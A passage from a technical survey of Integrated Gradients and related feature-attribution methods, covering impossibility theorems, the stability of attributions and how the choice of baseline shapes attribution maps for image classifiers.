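$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 4\min(x_2, 1), \qquad x' = (0,0), \qquad x = (2,2).$$

The output rises from 0 to 6. The second feature has a slope of 4 until it reaches 1 and 0 after that, so the gradient at the input is $(1,0)$. On the straight line, the first feature has a slope of 1 throughout and the second has a slope of 4 for the first half, so IG gives $(2,4)$. The choice of path makes no difference because $F$ is the sum of a function of $x_1$ and a function of $x_2$, so dummy, linearity and completeness determine the attributions. The Shapley value is also $(2,4)$.

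A defender of IG would say that this result corrects for saturation. The second feature supplied 4 of the 6 points, and setting it back to 0 would remove them, yet its gradient is zero. Srinivas and Fleuret call results of this kind counter-intuitive, because the feature with the larger attribution could change slightly in either direction without affecting the score.

Both descriptions are correct. IG accounts for the score's change from the baseline to its present value, so a doctor who wants to know which spots on a retina raised the grade needs the attributions. The gradient measures how the score would respond to small changes in the image, which is what an engineer needs to find out whether slightly different lighting would alter the grade.

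IG's ranking of the features can also change within a piece. When $x_2 > 1$, the attributions are $(x_1, 4)$, so the second feature ranks higher at $(2,2)$ and the first ranks higher at $(5,2)$, although the gradient is $(1,0)$ at both points.

### Why the two properties conflict

Srinivas and Fleuret's own example uses the baseline $(0,0)$ and a function with three cases:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 + 3x_2 & \text{if } x_1, x_2 \le 1 \\ 3x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_1, x_2 > 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

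| Input | Gradient | IG | Feature with more credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) | $x_2$ |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) | neither |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) | $x_1$ |

This function's output jumps, so no ReLU network can compute it. The straight line to the three inputs avoids the jumps by passing through $(1,1)$, where both formulas give 4. The line to $(2,4)$ crosses a jump, and the attributions for that input, $(3.5, 5)$, sum to 8.5 although the output rises by 10. The function $x_1 + 4\min(x_2,1)$ illustrates the same point and has no jumps.

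Completeness in the usual sense conflicts with weak dependence whenever two inputs in the same piece have different scores. Completeness requires their attributions to have different totals, but weak dependence requires the attributions to be the same. For example, for $x_1 + 4\min(x_2,1)$, the inputs $(2,2)$ and $(3,2)$ are in the same piece but have scores of 6 and 7.

Srinivas and Fleuret proved a stronger result by asking less of completeness. For them it is enough that one can compute $F(x) - F(x')$ from the two images and the attributions at each. The gradient of a linear model without a constant term passes this test, since the weights and the images determine the scores. Their proof has three steps:

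1. On one piece, the model is $w \cdot x + b$. With $D$ features, it has $D + 1$ parameters, namely $D$ weights and the constant $b$.
2. Under weak dependence, the attributions are a function of these parameters alone. Since there are only $D$ attributions, two different linear functions must share the same ones.
3. Choose two models that differ in this way on the input's piece and on the baseline's piece. Their attributions agree, but in general their changes in score do not, so nobody can compute the change from the attributions.

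The gradients at the baseline and the input can fail to reflect how much a function changes between them. For example, two functions of one feature are flat from 0 to 1, rise from 1 to 2 and are flat again from 2 to 3, but one rises by 1 and the other by 5. With baseline 0 and input 3, the gradient is zero at both ends for both functions.

Step 2 needs an assumption that the proof omits. Interleaving the digits of two real numbers packs both into one, so counting alone does not show that two functions have the same attributions. The step is valid if the attributions change continuously with the parameters.

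The paper's supplement names two exceptions. The first is an input and a baseline that lie in the same piece. The second is a network without biases, the constants that neurons add to their inputs. In such a network, if black is coded as zero, doubling a photograph's brightness doubles the score, and all darkened copies lie in the same piece as the original. IG from a black baseline then equals the gradient times the pixel value. Real classifiers don't scale this way, as the flattening scores in the 2016 brightness experiment showed. Srinivas and Fleuret add that the running averages stored in batch normalization layers, which rescale a network's internal values, also act as biases and are often much larger than the explicit ones.

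Their remedy, the full gradient, gives credit to the biases as well as the pixels. For a ReLU network with biases $b_k$,

$$F(x) = \sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,x_i + \sum_k \frac{\partial F}{\partial b_k}\,b_k.$$

The terms add up to the score, and the derivatives are constant within a piece. The first example equals $x_1 + 4 - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_2)$. In this form, at $(2,2)$, the first feature gets 2, the second gets 0, and the constant 4 at the output gets the remaining 4 points. But the function also equals $x_1 + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$, and in that form the 4 points go to the constant −1 inside the last neuron. The shares of the biases therefore depend on the implementation, and neither version shows a viewer that the 4 points came from $x_2$. Srinivas and Fleuret also combine the full gradient into a single image, but they concede that this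 image cannot have both properties, since it again has only one number per pixel.

### A baseline in the same piece

Akhtar and Jalwana wanted to avoid the counter-intuitive results without giving up path attribution. Their example is a two-piece function with slopes $(1,4)$ when both features are at most 1 and $(4,1)$ when both are larger, and its output jumps by one unit between the pieces. With baseline $(0,0)$, the IG formula gives $(3, 4.5)$ at the input $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(13, 7)$ at $(4,4)$. Their preprint reports $(3.5, 6.5)$ and $(20, 19)$, which do not follow from the formula. The error does not affect the argument, because the order of the features reverses between the two inputs with either set of numbers.

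The correct attributions sum to one unit less than the change in output, because the gradient does not capture the jump. Hentschel's *TreeIG* (2026) adapts IG to decision trees, whose output changes only in jumps, by attributing the jumps. Each jump in a tree occurs when one feature crosses a threshold, so that feature should clearly get the credit, but in Akhtar and Jalwana's example both features reach 1 at the same point on the path, so it is unclear which should get it.

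They respond to the problem by choosing a baseline in the same linear piece as the input. With baseline $(3,3)$, the attributions are $(-6, -1.5)$ at $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(4, 1)$ at $(4,4)$. In both cases, the first feature's attribution is now four times the second's, which matches the ratio of the slopes.

This solution is less than it seems. Inside one piece the gradient is constant, so every path from $x'$ to $x$ that stays in the piece gives

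$$A_i = w_i\,(x_i - x_i'),$$

where $w_i$ is the local weight of feature $i$. The integral adds nothing to a single gradient at the input. Even weak dependence does not hold, since two inputs in the same piece got $(-6, -1.5)$ and $(4, 1)$. The ratio of 4 appeared only because both features had moved by the same amount. For the input $(3.1, 4)$, the attributions are $(0.4, 1)$, and the second feature is ahead again. To get the same attributions throughout a piece, the baseline would have to move with the input and keep a constant distance from it in every feature. The attributions would then be fixed multiples of the weights, as with the gradient.

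Choosing a baseline in the same linear piece as the input also brings back the saturation problem. For $x_1 + 4\min(x_2, 1)$ at $(2,2)$, such a baseline needs $x_2' > 1$, for example $(1, 1.5)$. The attributions are then $(1, 0)$. They satisfy completeness, but only because the baseline's score already includes the 4 points contributed by the second feature. Paths were originally used to include the stretch where the function was still rising, and such a baseline excludes that stretch.

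On a large network, such a baseline may also be almost identical to the photograph. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) explains that a ReLU network acts as one linear model for all inputs with the same activation pattern, meaning that the same hidden neurons are on. Swain and Singhi estimated that exact IG would take about 14,000 gradients per image, one for each segment of the straight line from the baseline. If the segments were equally long, a pixel at full brightness (255) would change by less than 0.02 within each.

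Akhtar and Jalwana look for a baseline whose logits match those of the input. However, matching logits do not guarantee that the baseline and input lie on the same linear piece of the network. For example, the function $|x|$ has the same value at −1 and 1, but its slope is −1 at the first point and 1 at the second. If the logit under study matches exactly, the attributions must also sum to zero by completeness.

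*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to many baselines sampled from the neighbourhood of the input. If all of these lie in the input's piece, the average attribution of a pixel is its weight times its distance from the average baseline. If they are also scattered evenly around the input, every pixel gets an attribution of zero. Both teams report that their methods outperform earlier path methods in experiments. To the extent that the baselines shared a piece with the input, those experiments tested the gradient times a distance, and the choice of path had no effect on the results.

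### What a user can infer about the model

People often expect that brightening a pixel with positive attribution will raise the score, and that the score doesn't depend on a pixel with zero attribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines when such inferences are justified. It mentions a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result.

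They set the problem up as a test. A user wants to know how the model's output changes as feature $j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its present value. There are two candidate answers, such as "rising" and "falling". The user sees only the attributions and has to choose, perhaps with the help of a coin. Let $s_0$ be the user's lowest probability of being right over all models of the first kind, and $s_1$ the lowest over all models of the second kind. Tossing a coin gives $s_0 = s_1 = 0.5$, and always answering "rising" gives 1 and 0. Guessing without looking at the attributions therefore always gives $s_0 + s_1 = 1$. The main theorem states that with any complete and linear attribution method, the user cannot do better:

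$$s_0 + s_1 \le 1.$$

In this theorem, an attribution method is "linear" if, whenever the model is a sum $f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own term were the whole model. IG satisfies this condition, and so does SHAP, a popular family of methods based on the Shapley value.

The theorem also requires the baseline to differ from the input by more than $\delta$ in feature $j$, which is usually true of a black baseline unless the pixel is itself nearly black. Finally, for each candidate behaviour, the class of possible models must contain models that behave that way near the input and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not, and attributions do reveal a linear model's behaviour.

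The proof relies on the fact that completeness ties an attribution to the model's output at the baseline, which can change without affecting the model's behaviour near the input. The example in the table has one feature, with baseline 0, input 1 and $\delta = 0.2$. Each model is linear between the listed values.

| Model | $f(0)$ | $f(0.8)$ | $f(1)$ | $f(1.2)$ | Behaviour near the input | Attribution |
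|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | rising | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | falling | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | flat | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | rising | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | rising | −0.5 |

With a single feature, completeness alone determines the attribution, so these numbers hold for every complete method. A user who sees 0.5 will answer "rising" with some probability $p$. That answer is correct for model A and wrong for model B, so the user's success rates on the two models are $p$ and $1 - p$, which sum to 1. The same argument works for images, because a model's output may depend on only one pixel, and linearity then gives that pixel the attribution in the table.

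Bilodeau and colleagues point out that a complete and linear method therefore cannot even approximately satisfy weak dependence. If it did, its attributions would contain information about the local weights that a user could use to do better than random guessing.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is a worst-case result, showing that no rule for reading attributions works for every network in a class of models. Training produces only some of these networks, and attributions might be more informative for them. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge this and supplement the theorem with a result about averages and with experiments.

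The result about averages concerns models of the form $ax^n - x$ at the input 1, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. It states that if the average of $x'^n$ over the baselines is between 1/2 and 1, the attribution has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the models. This holds only under a further condition, for example that the baselines average zero. For $n = 2$, the sign is wrong for 31% of the models with an equal mix of the baselines 0.8 and −0.8, but for only 2% with the single baseline 0.8.

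The researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output was higher when the feature was above or below its original value, and whether the output varied unusually strongly. Then they checked how well the attributions predicted these results. IG and SHAP did about as well as random guessing in almost all cases. On the tabular data, simpler methods, including the plain gradient, sometimes did much better.

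On the images, every method performed close to random guessing, including the gradient. The gradient doesn't satisfy completeness, so completeness can't explain its failure. The image results are therefore consistent with the theorem, but they don't show that the methods failed for the reason the theorem gives.

The gradient does better in theory when the question is local enough. Over a very short distance, the output changes by roughly the slope times the distance, so the slope shows whether the model responds. Bilodeau and colleagues state this as a proposition with one distance $\delta$ for all models in the class, which requires a limit on how quickly the slope can change. Without that limit, a model can be flat for the first half of the distance and steep afterwards, and its gradient at the input is zero, the same as a constant model's.

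### Asking the model directly

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to state the question precisely and then run the model on altered inputs. Suppose the question is whether a pixel in a hospital's watermark affects the diagnosis from an X-ray. Assume that the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the pixel, and that a dependence matters if it shifts the score by $\varepsilon$ or more somewhere within a distance $\delta$. The user tries $n$ random values of the pixel and concludes that it matters if the score ever changes. An irrelevant pixel never causes a false alarm. If the shift reaches $\varepsilon$ at some value, it cannot fall back to zero within a distance of $\varepsilon/L$ on either side, so the chance of detecting it is

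$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five tries give a 92% chance. If the shift is largest at the end of the range, only one side counts, so the user needs about twice as many tries.

The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that may vary together. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance of success over 90% requires roughly 20,000 evaluations. By the same reasoning, twenty pixels would require about 200 million. The narrower question of whether the score would change if a grey patch covered the watermark takes only one extra evaluation.

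*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves its own impossibility result and compares it with that of Bilodeau and colleagues. Their result requires models with several linear pieces, whereas the *Sum-of-Parts* theorem applies to very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. For example, the product $x_1x_2$ equals 1 at $(1,1)$ and drops to 0 whether one feature or both are set to 0. To predict these drops by addition, the two attributions would each have to equal 1 and also sum to 1.

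The paper also shows that attributions to groups of features can represent such functions. For the product, the point goes to the pair of features as a whole. Srinivas and Fleuret give a similar example, in which a bicycle remains recognizable if any single pixel is missing, but much less so without a wheel.

### How far attributions move when the image changes slightly

A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant $K$ such that moving the input by a distance $d$ never changes the output by more than $Kd$. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that IG can lack this property on networks with ReLU or max functions. Their example is the function $|x_1 - x_2|$ with baseline $(0,0)$, where the attributions reverse sign when the input crosses the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$. Crossing it at $(1,1)$ changes the first attribution by 2, however short the step, so no $K$ is large enough.

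The attribution jumps because the kink passes through the baseline, which is the only case where a small change in the input can move the whole path from one side of the kink to the other. Otherwise, a straight path normally crosses the kink at one point, and that point shifts gradually as the input changes. Moving the kink slightly off the baseline replaces the jump with a steep slope. For $|x_1 - x_2 - 0.001|$, moving the input from $(1, 0.999)$ to $(1, 0.99)$ changes the first attribution from −1 to 0.8.

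Max-pooling can create such kinks. In ResNet-50, for example, the first convolution feeds into a max-pooling layer, which compares the outputs of one filter at neighbouring positions. These outputs share the same bias, so they are equal for a black image. As the photograph brightens, the position with the largest output at the end of the path has the largest output all the way along it. If a tiny change to the photograph moves the maximum to a neighbouring position, it therefore does so along the whole path. The effect on the map as a whole depends on how many comparisons are close.

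The bound for smooth models is $(M + L/2)\,d$, where $M$ bounds the size of the partial derivatives and $L$ bounds how much the gradient changes per unit of distance. The term $Md$ arises because the pixel's distance from the baseline changes by at most $d$, and this change is multiplied by an average gradient of at most $M$. The term $Ld/2$ arises because the path also moves. At time $t$ the old and new paths are $td$ apart, so the gradients differ by at most $Ltd$, which averages $Ld/2$ over the path.

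This bound does not help much for smooth copies of ReLU networks. Replacing the ReLUs in $|x_1 - x_2|$ with softplus of sharpness $\alpha$ gives $L = \alpha$. When the input moves from $(1, 1.01)$ to $(1, 0.99)$, the first attribution changes from −0.24 to 0.24 for $\alpha = 100$, and from −0.99 to 0.99 for $\alpha = 10{,}000$. The bound on this change is about 1 in the first case and about 100 in the second, although the attribution never exceeds about 1 in size.

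The gradient is more prone to jumps than IG. Any method with weak dependence, such as the gradient, gives constant attributions within each linear piece, so they jump at the border between neighbouring pieces with different attributions. For the saturated function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the gradient drops from 1 to 0 at $x = 1$, whereas the IG attribution with baseline 0 rises steadily to 1 and stays there. In a network without biases, however, IG from a black baseline equals the gradient times the pixel value, so it jumps where the gradient does.

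Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that continuous attributions, though stable, can fail to show which change to the input would alter a decision when the input is close to the decision boundary. A continuous attribution cannot reproduce the abrupt switch in the correct direction of change that can occur there.

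## Comparisons of baselines as stand-ins for absent pixels

The theorems take the baseline as given, but in practice the user has to choose it. Cost sharing offers little guidance, because a firm can calculate the cost of serving everyone except the agent who orders nothing. A classifier cannot run with an input missing, so the user has to replace a removed pixel with another value. That value also depicts something, as when a black patch could be a shadow, a tyre or a crow.

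Pascal Sturmfels, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee give a medical example in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. Suppose a network estimates a patient's risk partly from blood sugar. A blood sugar of zero is fatal, so zero is not a neutral baseline. If zero were the baseline and a patient had that level, IG would give blood sugar no credit for the high risk, because the patient's value equals the baseline.

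### Why a black baseline cannot credit a blackbird

This zero comes from the factor $x_i - x_i'$ in the IG formula, which is also zero for every black pixel when the baseline is black. The factor is small for dark pixels. A pixel with a brightness of 10 out of 255 changes only 4% as much as a white one, so with the same average gradient it gets 4% of the attribution. Other monotone paths also give black pixels zero attribution, since a pixel that starts and ends at black stays black along the whole path. The Shapley value gives them zero too, because switching a pixel from black to black changes nothing.

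A classifier with two pixels shows how much depends on the baseline. Let

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1(1 - x_2),$$

where $x_1$ is the brightness of the sky, $x_2$ is the brightness of a bird, 0 is black and 1 is white. The score is high for a dark bird against a bright sky. The photograph is $(1, 0)$, with a score of 1.

| Baseline | Score of baseline | Credit to sky | Credit to bird | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
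| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mid-grey (1/2, 1/2) | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| Inverted photograph (0, 1) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

With a black baseline, IG measures how much adding light contributed to the score. In an image of a dark bird against a white sky, only the sky gains light, so IG gives it all the credit, even though a white sky without the bird would score 0. With a white baseline, IG measures how much adding darkness contributed, so the bird gets all the credit.

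### Images of a single colour

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions explain the photograph's score rather than the difference between two substantial scores. They chose black because people see no object in a black image. They noted that pure noise shows no object either, but black may give cleaner maps of edges.

A low score alone does not make an image a good baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues warned that a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph can produce an image that scores zero for "elephant" but is still full of detail. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, object that several baselines can score zero. Their example is a cubic function of one variable that is zero at 1, 2 and 3, but by completeness all three baselines give that variable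 the same attribution. The two-pixel classifier is a better example, because three of its baselines score zero and each divides the credit differently.

*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that an all-black image is also an outlier for most trained networks, so the score they give it may mean little.

A white baseline has the same weakness for white pixels as a black one has for black pixels. A third option is the average colour of the training images, usually a greyish tone. IG then measures how much differences from that colour contributed, so a grey elephant may get little credit. The model's score for this baseline need not be near zero. Some users may have chosen it unknowingly, by using an array of zeros as the baseline after subtracting the mean from their images.

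IG satisfies all seven axioms with any fixed image as the baseline, under the conditions given earlier, and the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. The axioms therefore provide no reason to prefer a black baseline to a white or grey one.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee also tried a baseline that moves every pixel as far as possible from its value in the photograph, making dark pixels white and bright pixels black. No pixel then gets zero attribution just because its colour matches the baseline. But this baseline is a high-contrast negative that still shows the photograph's outlines, so it represents missing information poorly. A small change in a mid-grey pixel can also flip the sign of its attribution. For $F(x) = x$, an input of 0.49 has the baseline 1 and an attribution of −0.51, while an input of 0.51 has the baseline 0 and an attribution of 0.51.

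### Blurred copies and noise

A blurred baseline replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, so IG measures what the fine detail added to the score. Pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change, so they get little credit. The blackbird problem returns in another form when the bird is much wider than the blur, because the middle of its body stays black and only the area near its outline can get credit.

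When the baseline is a blurred copy of the image, the attributions sum to the score of the sharp image minus that of the blurred one. If the network still recognises a bird in the blurred copy, the attributions leave most of the score unexplained. The method still satisfies dummy, linearity and implementation invariance because the baseline does not depend on the model. Symmetry preservation guarantees much less, since it covers only pixels with equal baseline values, and two interchangeable pixels of equal brightness can have different neighbours and therefore different baseline values.

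Random noise doesn't favour any colour, but a single noise image will match the photograph at some pixels by chance, and those pixels get almost no attribution. Averaging the attributions over many noise images removes this effect. The attributions then sum to the photograph's score minus the average score of the noise images. In the two-pixel classifier, averaging over all brightness levels gives each pixel 3/8, the same as a mid-grey baseline. Like black images, noise images are unlike the images that networks are trained on.

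Another option is to add Gaussian noise to the photograph itself and use these noisy copies as baselines. Writing $x' = x + \varepsilon$, the average attribution is

$$A_i = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon\bigr)\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The version in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* lacks the minus sign, which makes no difference to maps of magnitudes. The total is the photograph's score minus the average score of its noisy copies, so this baseline measures whether noise tends to lower the score. Wherever the network is linear, positive and negative noise cancel and the exact attributions are zero. With $k$ samples and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, sampling error leaves values of typical size $\sigma|w_i|/\sqrt{k}$, where $w_i$ is the gradient. A map of magnitudes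 would therefore look like a grainy version of the gradient map, although it should be blank.

### Training images

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, use the training images themselves as baselines. Their method, Expected Gradients, averages IG over the training data $D$:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

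Each draw picks one training image and one random point on the line from it to the photograph, and requires computing one gradient. The researchers designed the method for training, where they penalise a network whose attributions have unwanted properties. One draw per training step is enough because the errors average out over many steps. They used 100 draws for the attribution maps in their figures.

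The attributions from Expected Gradients sum to the difference between an image's score, $F(x)$, and the average score over the training set. Black pixels can get credit, since most training images have some other colour at that position. For the probability of one of 1,000 equally common classes, a reasonably accurate network has an average of about 0.001, so the attributions add up to almost the whole score. A logit's average can be far from zero, so its attributions can add up to something far from the logit itself. The other axioms hold in the forms given earlier for averages over baselines.

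The attributions now depend on the data as well as the network. Suppose every training image for the two-pixel classifier has a bright sky, and half of them contain a black bird. The sky gets 0 and the bird gets 1/2. If half of the skies were black, independently of the birds, the sky and the bird would get 3/8 each, even with the same network and photograph. The first result may mislead users who want to know what the network responds to, because the score would fall to zero if the sky were black.

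### The comparison of 2020

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee published the first well-known side-by-side comparison in January 2020. They used one network, Inception V4 trained on ImageNet, and varied the baseline: constant colours, the maximum-distance image, a blurred copy, uniform noise, Gaussian noise around the photograph, and training images. Readers could switch the noise baselines between one random image and an average over 500 samples, and could change the strength of the blur and of the Gaussian noise.

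Changing the baseline visibly changed the maps for four photographs. With a constant-colour baseline, IG left out whatever had that colour, such as the black parts of a killer whale when the baseline was black. Averaging over many noise images removed the accidental gaps that a single one produced. Maps made with blur, Gaussian noise and training images all looked reasonable to the researchers, but they warned against trusting this impression, because people judge a map by where they expect the evidence to be, and the network may rely on something else. With the same number of samples, Expected Gradients was further from completeness than IG, because it has to average over images as well as positions on the path.

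One comparison of baselines reached "no conclusion about which one is the 'best.'" It did not treat tests that remove pixels from 1,000 photographs as decisive, partly because such tests also need a substitute for the removed pixels. It argued that each baseline contains an assumption about what "missing" means. The choice of baseline still affects measured results. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), the score of integrated gradients on a test that inserts and deletes pixels rose from 0.16 with an image of zeros to 0.30 with a blurred copy.

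### Adversarial images of other classes

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, use such images as the starting points of their paths. Their method, Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), measures what separates the predicted class from some other class. It works as follows:

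1. Choose a false class at random.
2. Compute the gradient of that class's probability and move every pixel by 0.05 in the direction that raises it.
3. Multiply each pixel's movement by the gradient of the true class's probability, and subtract the result from that pixel's running total. The minus sign is needed because the path runs from the adversarial image to the photograph, opposite to the search.
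4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network predicts the false class or the number of steps reaches a limit, such as 20.
5. Do this for several false classes, 20 in the ImageNet experiments, and add up the results.

Because step 2 moves every pixel by the same amount, dark pixels can get as much credit as bright ones. In one of the paper's examples, IG from a black baseline missed the shaded body of an elephant, while AGI highlighted it. In another, the choice of false class changed the map. When the alternative to "koala" was "toilet tissue", only the koala stood out. When it was "polecat", part of the tree trunk also stood out, which the researchers explained by noting that koalas live in trees and polecats don't.

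Pan and colleagues claim that AGI satisfies completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance. For a single false class, the attributions from the exact integral sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, where $x'$ is the adversarial image. For $k$ false classes, they sum to $kF(x)$ minus the sum of the $k$ adversarial images' scores, so the total usually grows with the number of classes sampled. With at most 20 steps of this size, completeness holds only approximately. Linearity fails in general because the baseline depends on the model.

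Each AGI search ends at a reference whose location depends on the step size, the limit and the false class, although the researchers present AGI as a method that needs no reference. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a related method that keeps IG's straight line and only replaces the baseline with an adversarial image. This makes the choice of reference explicit, but the method still does not satisfy linearity.

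### References near the input

Local Path Integration (LPI), the method that Yang and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2023, measures what distinguishes a photograph from others that the network treats similarly. The previous section examined its theoretical aim, which is to keep the baselines in the same linear piece as the input. In practice the researchers look for neighbours among the network's outputs:

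1. Run the network on all training images and record their logits.
2. Sort the logits into a few clusters, nine for VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34.
3. Divide each cluster into smaller ones. From each of these, keep the image closest to the centre, and weight it by the size of its small cluster.
4. For a new photograph, find the cluster to which its logits belong, draw 20 of the kept images according to their weights, and average as in Expected Gradients.

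The references are "near" the input only in a loose sense. Nine clusters for 1,000 classes leave more than 100 classes per cluster on average, and the references are complete photographs of other scenes. A straight line between two such photographs will normally cross a great many linear pieces, so the argument about sharing a piece hardly applies to the references the method uses. The argument's proof also drops the factor $x - x'$, without which the attributions would just be gradients.

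LPI can be understood as Expected Gradients with a narrower set of references. Yang and colleagues found that Expected Gradients often gives too much credit to the background, and comparing a photograph with similar ones may reduce this. Under their initial definition, the attributions sum to the photograph's score minus the weighted average score of its references. Their final formula breaks this rule because it draws references according to their weights and then multiplies by the weights again. LPI still satisfies the dummy axiom, but it does not satisfy linearity in general because its clusters depend on the network.

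### Baselines between black and the photograph

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, draw their baselines from the straight line itself. They start with an initial baseline $x'$, such as a black image, choose a random position $s$ between 0 and 1, and compute IG from that point to the photograph. The average over $s$ turns out to be a weighted version of ordinary IG:

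1. The baseline at position $s$ is $b_s = x' + s(x - x')$. The line from $b_s$ to $x$ is the remaining part of the original line.
2. Write $h_i(\alpha)$ for the partial derivative of $F$ with respect to feature $i$ at position $\alpha$ on the original line. IG from $b_s$ leaves out the derivatives before $s$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, b_s) = (x_i - x_i')\int_s^1 h_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

3. The derivative at position $\alpha$ counts whenever $s \le \alpha$. Call the probability of this $G(\alpha)$.
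4. The average over all $s$ is then

$$\mathrm{PSIG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 h_i(\alpha)\,G(\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

If every position is equally likely, $G(\alpha) = \alpha$. A single weighted sum then gives the same result without drawing any baselines, and it takes the same amount of computation as ordinary IG.

With these weights, the attributions no longer satisfy completeness in its usual form. They sum to $F(x)$ minus the average score along the line, which is small for a classifier that saturates early. If the score rises evenly until the photograph has a fifth of its brightness and then stays flat, the attributions add up to only a tenth of the rise. Uniform sampling suppresses the early gradients that IG was meant to collect.

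Dummy, linearity, implementation invariance and symmetry preservation still hold, but sensitivity(a) does not. For $F(x) = 4x - 3x^2$, the output rises from 0 at the baseline 0 to 1 at the input 1. The average output along the line is also 1, so the only feature gets an attribution of zero. Black pixels still get zero because the formula still contains the factor $x_i - x_i'$.

Kamalov and colleagues emphasise stability. They prove that uniform sampling cuts the variance of an attribution to a third if the gradients contain independent random noise at every point of the path. They confirm this on three functions of three variables, with such noise added to the gradients, but do not test an image classifier. The attributions themselves also shrink. When the gradient is constant, as in their linear test function, the attribution halves but its standard deviation falls only to 58% of its former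 value, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the attribution.

Liu and colleagues also place their baselines between a default image and the photograph, but off the straight line. Each baseline shows some patches of the photograph and the default image everywhere else, so the visible patches correspond to a group of players in Shapley's game. Averaging IG over such baselines is supposed to approximate the relative sizes of the Shapley values. For the running example $x_1x_2^2$, this average is $(5/12, 7/12)$, halfway between IG and the Shapley value. The attributions again sum to $F(x)$ minus the average score of the baselines. The argument requires sampling all group sizes equally, but the printed algorithm doesn't do this. With ten patches, about 86% of its baselines show either none of the photograph or nine tenths of it.

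### A free choice or a correct one

Researchers disagree about whether any of these baselines could be the right one. On one view, an attribution explains why the network gave an image this score rather than the score it gives the baseline, so the baseline is part of the question. The koala example fits this view, since each map can be correct for its own comparison. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and ask researchers to report the reference they used.

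Some support comes from outside image classification. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to imitate a small weather-like system whose equations are known, and derived reference explanations from those equations. They needed separate references for methods with a user-chosen baseline and methods with a built-in one, because the two kinds measure different things. Photographs have no known equations from which to derive such references.

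*Back to the Baseline* (2025) takes the opposing view, for the images used in deletion tests, that people are poor judges of what counts as empty for a network. It argues that a black or grey patch looks empty to people but can carry information for a network, depending on its training, so an empty image should be one that produces no activation at the network's output. Erion and colleagues hold that using the training data removes the need to choose a reference, while *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) presents adversarial images as a way to define the baseline unambiguously from the model.

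These definitions replace one choice with others, such as which dataset to use, how many clusters to form or which false classes to sample. They also conflict. According to *Back to the Baseline*, an empty image should not depend on the input. Its example is a network that recognises a husky by the surrounding snow. A fill-in derived from the photograph replaces the snow with more snow, so the evidence remains. With IG, those pixels would barely change along the path and would receive little attribution. In contrast, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which deals with medical images, calls for a baseline close to the input, a plausible image that resembles the patient's own but no longer contains evidence of the disease.

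Different purposes call for different baselines. A doctor who wants to know why a retina got a high grade can compare it with a healthy version of the same eye, since the features common to both do not explain the grade. An engineer who suspects that the network relies on the camera's black border needs a baseline without that border, and the healthy version would still have it. The data and the model can show that a baseline is unsuitable, for example because the network already gives it a high grade, but they cannot determine which comparison the user wants.

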